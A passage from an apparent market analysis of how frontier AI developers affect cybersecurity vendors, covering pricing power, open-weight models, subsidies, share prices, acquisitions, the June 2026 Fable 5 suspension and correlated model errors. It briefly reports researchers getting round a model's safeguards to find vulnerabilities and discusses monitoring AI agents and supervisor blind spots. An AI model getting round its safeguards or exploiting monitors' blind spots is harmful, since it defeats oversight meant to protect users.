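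The developer can also absorb some of the vendor's profit without taking any of its customers. If the vendor's next-best model would cost it 3 more per customer, counting fees, extra work and poorer results, the developer can raise its price by almost 3 and the vendor will stay. That adds nearly 300 a year. If the vendor had no alternative, it might have to give up most of its profit. Price rises and delays are much harder for outsiders to detect than a refusal to supply, especially while the contracts are private.

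### Other closed models

Large security vendors have at least two model suppliers. Anthropic named six vendors in April, and five of them (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz) were also among OpenAI's partners in June. The sixth, Microsoft, sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI both supply Wiz, which belongs to Google, a rival developer.

Having two suppliers protects a vendor less if it uses GPT only in its cloud product and Claude only in its incident-response service. Regularly running both models on the same work would protect it better but cost more. Specialized access is harder to replace. A firm that relied on Daybreak Red to develop exploits would have to pass Anthropic's separate vetting before doing similar work with Claude.

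All three leading developers also sell or preview code-scanning agents, so a scanner vendor can't escape the conflict of interest by switching developers. Competition between them still gives the vendor some protection. If Anthropic refused to supply it, OpenAI could collect the 10 per customer that Anthropic had given up. OpenAI would gain little by refusing too, unless it expected many of the vendor's customers to choose Codex Security. The risk would be greater if one developer's models became clearly better than the others at security work.

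### Open-weight models as a second source

If a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer can't cut off its access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the original developer can't change or retire a copy once someone has it. AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

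GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a vendor running a model on its own hardware might pay more or less.

Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI on 16 July, is stronger than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it for the British and American governments in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

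| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on developing exploits for a browser component | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Tasks in which the exploit could run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a vendor with ordinary access to those models would have seen a smaller gap on these tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

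All of these tests measure how well models attack, but most security vendors need a model that finds flaws, sorts alerts or suggests repairs. A weaker model may be good enough for those jobs. In the alert-sorting study by Tsegai and colleagues, a small open-weight model almost matched GPT-4.1. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems in July. A vendor could limit the effect of a price rise by using a frontier model only for its hardest searches and an open-weight model for the rest.

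Kimi K3 is expensive to run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each. A large vendor could afford the machines, and a small one could rent access from a hosting company. The small vendor would then depend on a supplier again, but it could switch hosts without changing the model. It would also have to check Moonshot's terms, because the weights come with a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

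The July comparison probably understates what the best closed models can now do. In AISI's December report, two newer OpenAI models broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never breached. Open-weight models may have improved as well. A lag of several months matters most to a vendor that promises to find whatever the latest attackers could find, and much less to one that sorts routine alerts.

Political opposition may limit this alternative more than performance does. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They also warned that removing the models later would take years and called for stronger American open models.

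This is a recommendation, not a law, but many large security vendors sell to federal agencies, utilities and banks. A vendor that used Kimi K3 in its product might have to maintain a second version for those customers. Some vendors would presumably avoid Chinese models altogether instead. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that people commonly underestimate both how capable open-weight models are as a hedge and how politically exposed they are.

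A ban would also give American closed developers more bargaining power over price. In the earlier example, the developer could raise its price by almost 3 per customer because the vendor's next-best model cost 3 more to use. If that model were Kimi K3, and the best permitted alternative cost 8 more than the developer's model, the developer could raise its price by almost 8. An American open-weight model similar in quality to Kimi K3 would reduce the possible increase again.

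### A billion dollars of subsidized access

OpenAI also deals directly with organizations that its partners might serve. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, starting in the United States. OpenAI aims for recipients to use the subsidized access within six months. It gives priority to organizations with limited security resources, such as water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

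The programme offers considerable public benefit. Many of these organizations run old systems with few or no security staff, and a small water utility that uses Daybreak probably would not have bought an expensive scanner instead. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It reports that they could find and test fixes without interrupting the water supply. It has also started a pilot to train public-sector defenders with MS-ISAC, an organization that shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies. The training may be worth more than the credits to a utility without a security team.

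The programme can also be read as a way to win customers. Six months is long enough for a utility to build its routines around OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI has not promised free use afterwards. The $1 billion commitment is also large for the market. Gartner's figures imply global spending on application security of about $4.9 billion in six months, so the commitment is about a fifth of that, although Daybreak covers more than code. The cost to OpenAI is probably lower. If the commitment consisted entirely of credits valued at list price, and each dollar of use cost OpenAI 40 cents to serve, it would spend $400 million.

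A government agreement announced a week later fits the commercial reading better. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for American public bodies at every level of government and halves their usage charges. All verified government bodies can also get Daybreak Blue at half price, but Red stays at full price. The agreement runs for 27 months, to the end of 2028. More than a million government employees already have ChatGPT, and one million licences at the usual fee would bring in $180 million a year. Microsoft's free G5 upgrade, which agencies later paid to keep, shows why a supplier might give up such revenue for a while.

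Direct discounts can also hurt OpenAI's own partners. If a city's monthly scans use $20,000 of computing at list price, the city pays $10,000 when it buys directly from OpenAI. A vendor that paid list price for the same computing would pay $10,000 more than the city, before adding any charge for its own work. Whether partners get the discount when they serve governments is unknown. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* lists partner services among the kinds of support that applicants aren't guaranteed to receive, which suggests that some of the $1 billion may go to vendors.

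The credits seem to be mostly a public benefit, because they favour organizations that buy little security today, while the government agreement looks more like customer acquisition, because it covers rich agencies as well as poor ones and lasts long enough to shape what they buy next. OpenAI is giving up revenue on both, so neither is absorption yet. The government agreement would become absorption if agencies dropped a vendor's product during the discount and then paid OpenAI full price in 2029.

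## How security vendors have fared and responded

On Friday 20 February 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Code Security, and shares in security companies fell sharply. Forrester measured that day's falls from open to close. CSIS gives rough figures for the following Monday for some of the same companies.

| Company | Main business | 20 February | 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Storing and checking software packages | −24.6% | – |
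| GitLab | Code storage and programming tools | −8.7% | – |
| Okta | Identity | −8.3% | about −6% |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | −7.3% | about −11% |
| Cloudflare | Network | −7.1% | – |
| Zscaler | Network | −4.3% | about −11% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | −1.1% | about −3% |

News reports usually measure a share's daily change from the previous day's close, which made Friday's losses look slightly larger. CTech reported that CrowdStrike fell 8% and SailPoint, an identity security company, fell 9.4%. On that measure, CrowdStrike lost about 18% in two trading days. SecurityWeek's *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* reported that some companies had partly recovered by Tuesday.

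These falls don't closely match what the product does, since most of the companies in the table don't sell code scanners. Forrester blamed "sentiment contagion" for the losses in identity, endpoint and network security. The four companies that CSIS considered most exposed (Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck) are private, so investors worried about code-scanning businesses had no shares in them to sell. Some may have sold shares in the most similar listed companies instead.

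Investors were already nervous about software in general. CSIS notes that the sector lost about $830 billion in six trading days after Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude earlier in the year.

### What a share price can show

A share price reflects investors' guesses about a company's profits many years ahead. Suppose a vendor's share would be worth $100 if the vendor keeps its customers and $40 if AI developers take most of them. If investors put the chance of that loss at 5%, the share is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = $97. An announcement that raises the chance to 18% cuts the value to about $89, a fall of 8%, even though no customer has left and investors still think the vendor will probably keep its customers.

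An 8% fall can therefore be a reasonable response to news without being evidence of displacement. It also doesn't show which form of absorption investors expect. They might expect customers to cancel, or vendors to keep their customers but hand most of the profit to their model suppliers. A rise is just as ambiguous, because a vendor can lose its scanning business and gain more elsewhere.

Share prices sometimes move in the opposite direction from a company's results. In June, CrowdStrike's shares fell after a quarter in which its annual recurring revenue had grown 24% to $5.51 billion, according to *CrowdStrike shares sink even as revenue, EPS top estimates*.

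### From the April low to November

Two more sell-offs followed in the spring. Reports that Anthropic was developing Mythos set off the first on 27 March. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributes that sell-off to fears of lower demand for traditional security services. The second came in April, after Anthropic announced the model. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) estimates that the April sell-off erased close to $30 billion of market value.

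Privette tracks 13 large listed security companies. At its April low, the group was down 25.6% from 2 January. It was up 74.0% from 2 January by the end of September and 64.4% by 2 November, when the S&P 500 was up 10.0%. By then the group was worth more than twice as much as at its low. *Cybersecurity Goes Vertical* (Smith, 2026) reports that a separate cybersecurity fund also recovered and was up about 22% for the year on 5 June.

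Most of the gain Privette reports came from CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which contributed 47.4 points, while the other 11 companies contributed 17. The index starts with an equal number of shares in each company, so a $400 share counts ten times as much as a $40 one. Palo Alto's price rose from $148.70 at the close on 20 February to about $362 in mid-November. Zscaler's rose only about 22% from that close to the announcement of its sale in November.

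By September, AI developers' announcements were having the opposite effect on investors. Castellano (2026) reports in *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* that security shares surged after Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI agents could act outside their boundaries. Privette thinks investors had misread the situation in the spring, because finding a flaw is now perhaps the easiest part of the job, and getting a fix approved, installed and checked across a large company is much harder. AI developers were also creating demand for security by finding so many flaws and helping people write so much new software. This explanation is plausible, but Privette's charts show only that the announcements and price moves happened at about the same time.

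### Sales at CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks

Sales are better evidence than share prices. In November, CrowdStrike reported annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $6.26 billion, up 27% from a year earlier. It added $419.2 million of that during the quarter, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025. ARR growth has accelerated for five quarters in a row, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). If customers were replacing CrowdStrike's products with AI agents, growth should have slowed, unless new customers were arriving faster than old ones left.

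Palo Alto's headline figures look stronger still, partly because of acquisitions. Its revenue for August to October rose 39% to $3.44 billion, and its "next-generation" ARR, which leaves out hardware and some older subscriptions, rose 66% to $9.73 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). This year's total, unlike last year's, includes sales from two companies Palo Alto bought: CyberArk, an identity company acquired in February for $25 billion, and Chronosphere, which monitors software systems.

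The effect of the two purchases is easiest to calculate for February to April, because Palo Alto Networks reported the revenue from them separately. Total revenue rose 31% to $3.0 billion, including $388 million from the purchases. Without them, revenue would have been about $2.61 billion, up 14% from $2.29 billion.

No such split is available for the November results, so the growth of the older business has to be estimated. Revenue a year earlier was about $2.48 billion. If the purchased businesses brought in $390 million to $500 million, the older business grew by 19% to 23%.

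| Palo Alto Networks | Reported growth | Estimated growth without the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, February to April 2026 | 31% | about 14% |
| Revenue, August to October 2026 | 39% | roughly 19% to 23% |

A year earlier, before the CyberArk purchase, Palo Alto Networks (2025) had reported revenue growth of 16%. The older business therefore seems to be growing at least as fast as it did before Mythos, though at only about half the headline rate. As a rough check, the company forecasts ARR of about $11.5 billion in July 2027, up 26% from $9.10 billion in July 2026, with CyberArk included in both figures.

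Palo Alto's growth was also fairly broad. In the financial year to July, revenue rose 17% in network and AI security and 25% in Cortex, its security operations platform, according to 金融界's Chinese-language account of the September earnings call, *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026). Revenue at Idira, formerly CyberArk, rose 21%, calculated as if Palo Alto had owned the business in both years.

A security vendor's annual recurring revenue can grow even as profit shifts to AI developers, but such a shift would show up as a falling gross margin. The accounts in the September release from Palo Alto Networks (2026) imply that its gross margin fell to 67.6% for May to July, from 73.2% a year earlier.

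However, the CyberArk purchase could explain the whole fall in margin. When a company buys another, it writes off the value of the acquired technology and customer relationships over several years. Palo Alto's quarterly write-offs for acquisitions rose from $37 million to $281 million. If the entire increase counted as a cost of delivering products, it would lower the margin by about seven points, which is more than the actual fall. Some of it probably counts as a sales cost instead, which would leave part of the fall unexplained. The accounts don't list spending on AI models separately, so they don't show whether model suppliers are taking a larger share.

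### The companies that sell code scanners

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks mainly sell runtime products, so their growth is weak evidence about companies whose main product does the same job as Claude Security.

Code-scanning specialists publish much less, and their best-known valuations all date from before the first commercial security agents appeared. Investors valued Snyk at $7.4 billion and Veracode at about $2.5 billion in 2022, and put $100 million into Semgrep in early 2025. A new valuation or sale would be informative, but a buyer might pay for a specialist's customer list while expecting its scanner to become worthless.

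The fall in JFrog's share price in February is the most striking figure in the table, but it's an awkward test of whether AI developers will displace security vendors. JFrog's revenue had grown about 24% in 2025, so poor results didn't cause the fall. Forrester argues that AI agents directly threaten JFrog's controls over the software supply chain. But JFrog's core business is storing finished packages and delivering them to the machines that run them, and a company that scanned its own code with Claude would still need that service. Glenn Weinstein, who runs JFrog's rival Cloudsmith and so has an interest in this argument, told SecurityWeek that most code in use comes from third parties as finished packages.

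Listed vulnerability management specialists have grown more slowly than their market, but this is also weak evidence that AI developers are displacing them, because other security platforms may be taking their customers. CSIS had predicted that vendors that test running programs, including Rapid7, would probably grow as AI found more flaws in code. Rapid7's falling revenue doesn't support that prediction, although such testing is only one of its products.

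It may be too early for losses to show. Customers usually buy scanners on contracts of a year or more, and Anthropic opened Claude Security to all Enterprise customers only on 30 April. If renewal dates are spread evenly, about 58% of one-year contracts had come up for renewal by the end of November, but only 19% of three-year contracts. If a fifth of customers left at renewal, vendors would have lost about 12% of their customers on one-year contracts and 4% of those on three-year contracts by then.

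| Contract length | Renewals due in seven months | Customers lost if a fifth leave at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 58% | 12% |
| Three years | 19% | 4% |

A vendor could easily hide a 4% loss behind new sales, or keep its customers by cutting its price. Outsiders would need renewal rates and revenue per customer to tell which was happening, but private companies rarely publish either.

Forrester's analysts expect the pressure to come from finance departments. If a scanner adds little to what an agent in an existing subscription can do, renewing it becomes optional, and a chief financial officer may notice that before the head of security does. This forecast concerns six-figure contracts and is consistent with the economics of bundling, but it doesn't show that customers have cancelled any.

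Anthropic has a growing number of customers it can offer a scanner to. Resilient Cyber cites an index from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and payment software, in which the share of businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in a month early this year. The index covers companies that use Ramp and counts spending on Anthropic for any purpose, so it doesn't show how many of these businesses scan code with Claude or have stopped paying for another scanner.

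Specialized vendors have some ways to adapt. Forrester notes that their products now prioritize the flaws that matter most instead of trying to report every one, and propose corrected code where programmers already review changes. Vendors can also use a language model to sort their own scanner's reports. Resilient Cyber cites research in which combining a model with conventional static analysis cut false alarms by 91%.

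Security vendors may keep their business longer among customers with old code. Forrester argues that agents can fix flaws almost continuously in new code that AI wrote and maintains, but that most organizations aren't ready to let agents make large changes to older systems. An insurer with a 20-year-old claims program, for example, would still have to decide which flaws to fix first and who should test the changes. A scanner vendor with a good record of past findings could help with both, although the insurer could eventually ask an AI developer's agent to do the same work.

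### Products that secure AI agents

Security vendors have also begun selling tools to monitor and control their customers' AI agents. An insurer, for example, might let an agent read claims and draft letters to customers. The agent would have an account, like an employee, and could do damage if a malicious email misled it. The insurer would need to know which agents it runs and what each is allowed to access, and be able to stop one that suddenly starts copying the claims database.

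CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, which secures AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) within its first year. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS has more than 1,000 customers and almost $170 million in ARR five quarters after launch, an average of about $170,000 a customer. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, called Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history.

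These are fast starts, but each product accounts for less than 2% of its company's ARR. CrowdStrike's total ARR rose by about $1.3 billion in a year, so Falcon Guardian can account for at most about 8% of the increase. The indirect effect may be larger. Arora attributes part of Idira's recent growth to customers who need to control their agents' accounts and permissions, but when a customer buys identity software for its staff and agents in a single purchase, nobody can say how much of it is due to the agents.

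The surge in newly discovered flaws is another source of demand. Arora said in November that disclosures of critical flaws were running at nearly seven times last year's monthly average, and that IT teams could not patch fast enough without breaking working systems. Palo Alto sells "virtual patching", which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw while the customer prepares the real fix. Arora also blamed hasty patches and configuration changes for part of a recent series of outages, but did not name any of them. Palo Alto has a commercial interest in these claims, but Epoch AI's count of serious flaws also rose to about five times its earlier record in July, so the pressure on IT teams is probably real.

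This demand helps explain how AI developers can take over a task and still increase sales at security vendors. An agent that finds 100 flaws in the insurer's old systems may replace a scanner, but it also gives the insurer reason to buy temporary protection against each flaw. The extra sales go to companies that control firewalls and laptops, so they do little to help a specialist that sold only the scanner.

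### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler

CrowdStrike announced on 23 November that it would buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler checks the traffic between a company's staff, their applications and the internet. According to *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026), the deal aims to combine device protection with network access controls, partly to secure AI agents.

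The insurer's letter-writing agent shows why a customer might want both products. CrowdStrike's software on the laptop can detect that the agent has opened an unusual number of claims, while Zscaler's service can detect and block a large file on its way to an unknown server. A vendor that owned both could combine these observations and stop the transfer under one set of rules. Separate vendors can exchange the same information, but someone has to build and maintain the connection.

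There are also commercial reasons. Customers are already consolidating their purchases through CrowdStrike's Flex licence, which has them commit to a total sum and choose from CrowdStrike's products. Zscaler would add a large product line to that bundle and put CrowdStrike in more direct competition with Palo Alto. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called network security the industry's largest addressable market.

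CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler still needs approval from regulators and a shareholder vote, and the companies expect to close it between August 2027 and January 2028, according to *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026). For each of their shares, Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares, which were worth about $260 when the deal was announced, a 34% premium. Because CrowdStrike is paying in shares, the recovery in its share price made the purchase much cheaper than it would have been in April.

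The deal isn't absorption, because neither company is a frontier developer. It does little to keep either company's customers from switching to a bundled code scanner, but neither company depends on selling code scanners. It might make absorption harder in endpoint and network security, because customers could buy a larger bundle from a security vendor. With more than $10 billion in combined ARR, the combined company should also be able to negotiate better prices and terms with its model suppliers.

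### Palo Alto's agreement to buy Applied Compute

Palo Alto's $4.5 billion agreement to buy Applied Compute, announced on 18 November, addresses its dependence on AI developers more directly. Applied Compute further trains open-weight models for a particular company's work, a step known as post-training. Palo Alto will pay in shares and expects to complete the purchase by the end of April 2027, if American antitrust authorities approve it.

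Arora says Palo Alto set out to train its own models and evaluated nine providers before deciding to buy the best one. Applied Compute's researchers will work on Palo Alto's security products, which could reduce how much the company needs to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI. Palo Alto will also sell model training to customers that want a model adapted to their own data that runs where they choose. Arora wants to "get in the token flow", meaning Palo Alto would earn money whenever customers use these models.

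The $4.5 billion price is about 45 times Applied Compute's annualized revenue, which reached $100 million within 18 months of the company's founding. At present, the business would add about 1% to Palo Alto's annual recurring revenue (ARR). Palo Alto expects it to bring in more than $1 billion in ARR by the 2029 financial year, and Arora believes it will "dwarf" cybersecurity if it works (Dina, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock*).

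Arora's technical argument for the deal is that a security company can't reliably supervise an AI application without knowing how the application is supposed to behave. Palo Alto would therefore train the model that does the work alongside a second model that monitors it. For example, the insurer's monitoring model could learn that the letter-writing agent normally opens one claim at a time.

Knowing how an agent works would probably help a company build a model to supervise it, but it isn't clear that the same company has to train both. Endpoint vendors have always monitored other people's programs using records of what those programs do. A supervisor from the agent's own developer might also share the agent's blind spots, as a model might when it reviews its own code. An insurer might therefore prefer a supervisor from a different company, even if that company knew less about how the agent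 worked.

The purchase moves Palo Alto into part of the AI developers' business, but it also leaves the company dependent on whoever releases the open-weight models it starts from. Post-training can make an existing model much better at a particular job, but building a frontier model is a different business. Palo Alto would probably still buy the strongest models for difficult searches, though with more bargaining power over their price.

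### Security companies that AI developers have bought

Google's purchase of Wiz is the clearest case of a frontier AI developer absorbing a security vendor by acquisition. In March 2025, Google agreed to pay $32 billion in cash for Wiz, one of the fastest-growing cloud security companies. Wiz's customers now pay Google, even if they use the product exactly as before.

Google wouldn't have paid $32 billion for Wiz if its own models could replace Wiz's product, so the acquisition doesn't show that AI made the product unnecessary. Google also had a reason to buy Wiz that had little to do with models. It competes with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and Wiz gave it security customers on all three clouds. Google bought Mandiant in 2022 for similar reasons, before its models could do much security work. Neither purchase is therefore good evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI will buy a large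 vendor.

OpenAI has agreed to buy at least one security start-up, Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for weaknesses such as a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in text. The deal, announced in March 2026, gave OpenAI a small part of the market for securing AI systems, where CrowdStrike and Palo Alto are now growing quickly. Anthropic's better-known purchases are tools for programmers, such as Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have bought a security vendor close to the size of Wiz.

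Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to wait before buying code-scanning specialists, even though the specialists' scanners would complement their agents. Both developers already have capable agents and a route to programmers, so they would be paying mainly for contracts, customer relationships and records of past findings. All of these might become cheaper if customers started leaving, which gives a specialist's owners a reason to sell before its renewal figures get worse.

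## What fails together when many defenders use the same models

Security vendors can keep their customers and still come to depend on the same few models. In April, six vendors were building Anthropic's Opus 4.7 into their products. An insurer might buy endpoint protection from CrowdStrike, cloud security from Wiz and incident response from SentinelOne, yet rely on one model for the AI features of all three.

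Sharing a model exposes its users to three common risks. The service can stop for all of them at once. The model can keep running but miss the same flaw at every company that uses it. Or an intruder can break into the developer and steal or alter something its customers rely on. These risks arise whether AI developers replace security vendors or only supply them.

Buying from several vendors gives little protection against the failure of a model they all use. If three vendors' AI features are each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will be unavailable at once about one millionth of the time. If the cause is always the shared model, that rises to 1%. The vendors' ordinary software would still collect telemetry and block known threats, and a vendor with a tested connection to a second model could switch to it. Five of the six vendors also work with OpenAI. But the insurer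 probably can't tell which features use which model, or whether a vendor has ever practised switching.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

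The government's export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its other models kept running.

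Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task, and that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The National Security Agency had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, according to The Next Web (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

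Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead. An insurer that used Fable 5 to check code could therefore get some answers from a weaker model, so it would need to record which model produced each result.

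This was a fairly mild test of dependence. Customers had used the models for only three days, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But the flaws were simple, and Anthropic had an interest in that result because it was arguing that the report didn't justify the order. An order that covered all of a developer's models, or came after customers had relied on a model for a year, would do much more damage.

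A second American supplier might not have helped. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate computers and staff, so a technical fault at one is unlikely to stop the other, but a single government can restrict both. Woodward and Rogoyski add that existing continuity plans had not allowed for a shutdown in which the supplier's systems work but the law forbids it to provide them. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, so customers have some reason to prepare for another interruption.

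### The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

The best-known shared failure in security, which didn't involve language models, began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a routine file of detection settings to its endpoint software on Windows computers. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of data, but another part of the program supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing one from memory it shouldn't have accessed. Because the software ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

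Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little for computers that had already received it. Staff often had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. After ten days, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

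In June 2026, an insurer that lost its code-scanning agent could have delayed its next release, or used an older scanner and checked the new code again in July. The loss would have led to a break-in only if the insurer released a flaw that the agent would have caught and an attacker found it before the insurer fixed it. In July 2024, the insurer's claims handlers would have been unable to start their laptops. Even a longer interruption is therefore much less harmful when the product only gives advice.

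This difference will shrink if customers let AI agents act without approval. Suppose an identity product uses a model to assess suspicious logins, and the model stops responding. If the product lets those logins through, a thief with a stolen password may get in. If it blocks them, some claims handlers can't work. The insurer should know which the product will do before buying it.

An advisory tool can also become essential if the people it replaced have left. Suppose a monitoring firm receives 10,000 alerts a day, a model sorts 8,000 of them, and the firm employs enough analysts for the other 2,000. Without the model, the analysts can read only one alert in five. Other firms that use the same model would be short of analysts on the same day, so temporary staff would be hard to hire.

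### When the same flaw escapes everyone

Suppose 100 insurers use similar code with the same flaw, and each insurer's scanner has a 20% chance of missing it. If the scanners' mistakes are unrelated, about 20 insurers remain exposed. If all 100 use one scanner that always gives the same answer, there is an 80% chance that none is exposed and a 20% chance that all are. The average number exposed is 20 in both cases, but an attacker gains far more from a method that works on 100 companies at once.

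Computer security specialists call this kind of dependence a monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. Dan Geer and six other specialists made the best-known case against it in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). At the time, Microsoft's Windows ran on nearly all personal computers, and a worm called Blaster had just spread through hundreds of thousands of them. Geer and his colleagues argued that one flaw in Windows could endanger most of the world's computers, and that Microsoft worsened the problem by making it hard for customers to leave. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in a critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the report, and Geer lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft.

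Critics replied that a company with two operating systems has to learn, configure and patch both, and that an attacker may need a flaw in only one of them to get in. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider pointed out that many attacks exploit bad settings, which are easier to correct when every machine is alike. They also argued that software makers could get much of the benefit of variety by automatically varying copies of one product, for example by arranging each copy differently in memory, so that an exploit written for one copy won't work on another.

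Two runs of the same model often find different flaws, so two insurers using the same AI agent may miss different things. This variation helps less with flaws that the model consistently fails to recognize, because it will miss them at every insurer.

Changing to another developer's model may not remove those blind spots either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match about a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also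 found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Neither study tested code scanning, and both used models that are now old.

The Illinois test of code review by Yang and colleagues offers more relevant evidence. The weakest of the eight models missed 67.5% of the 265 flaws. If all eight had been that weak and their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 11 misses in common. Most or all of the others did better, which lowers the expected number further, but the eight had 23 misses in common, so their misses are clearly related. This doesn't prove that they learned the same bad habits, since some flaws may be hard for any reviewer.

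A simple calculation shows how much this reduces the value of a second scanner. Suppose two scanners each miss 20% of flaws. A correlation of 0 between their misses means that a miss by one gives no information about the other, while a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

*joint miss rate = 0.2 × 0.2 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8*

With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.096 = 13.6%.

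| Correlation between misses | Flaws both scanners miss, of 1,000 | Extra flaws the second scanner finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.18 | 69 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 64 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

The 0.6 is only an illustration, and Kim and colleagues' 60% is a different measure, but the correlation of about 0.18 comes from Snyk's test of real scanners. Of the 108 flaws in that test, Snyk Code missed 19, Claude Code with Opus 5 missed 23, and both missed 7. The sample is small, but a correlation this low makes sense because a rule-based scanner and a language model search in very different ways.

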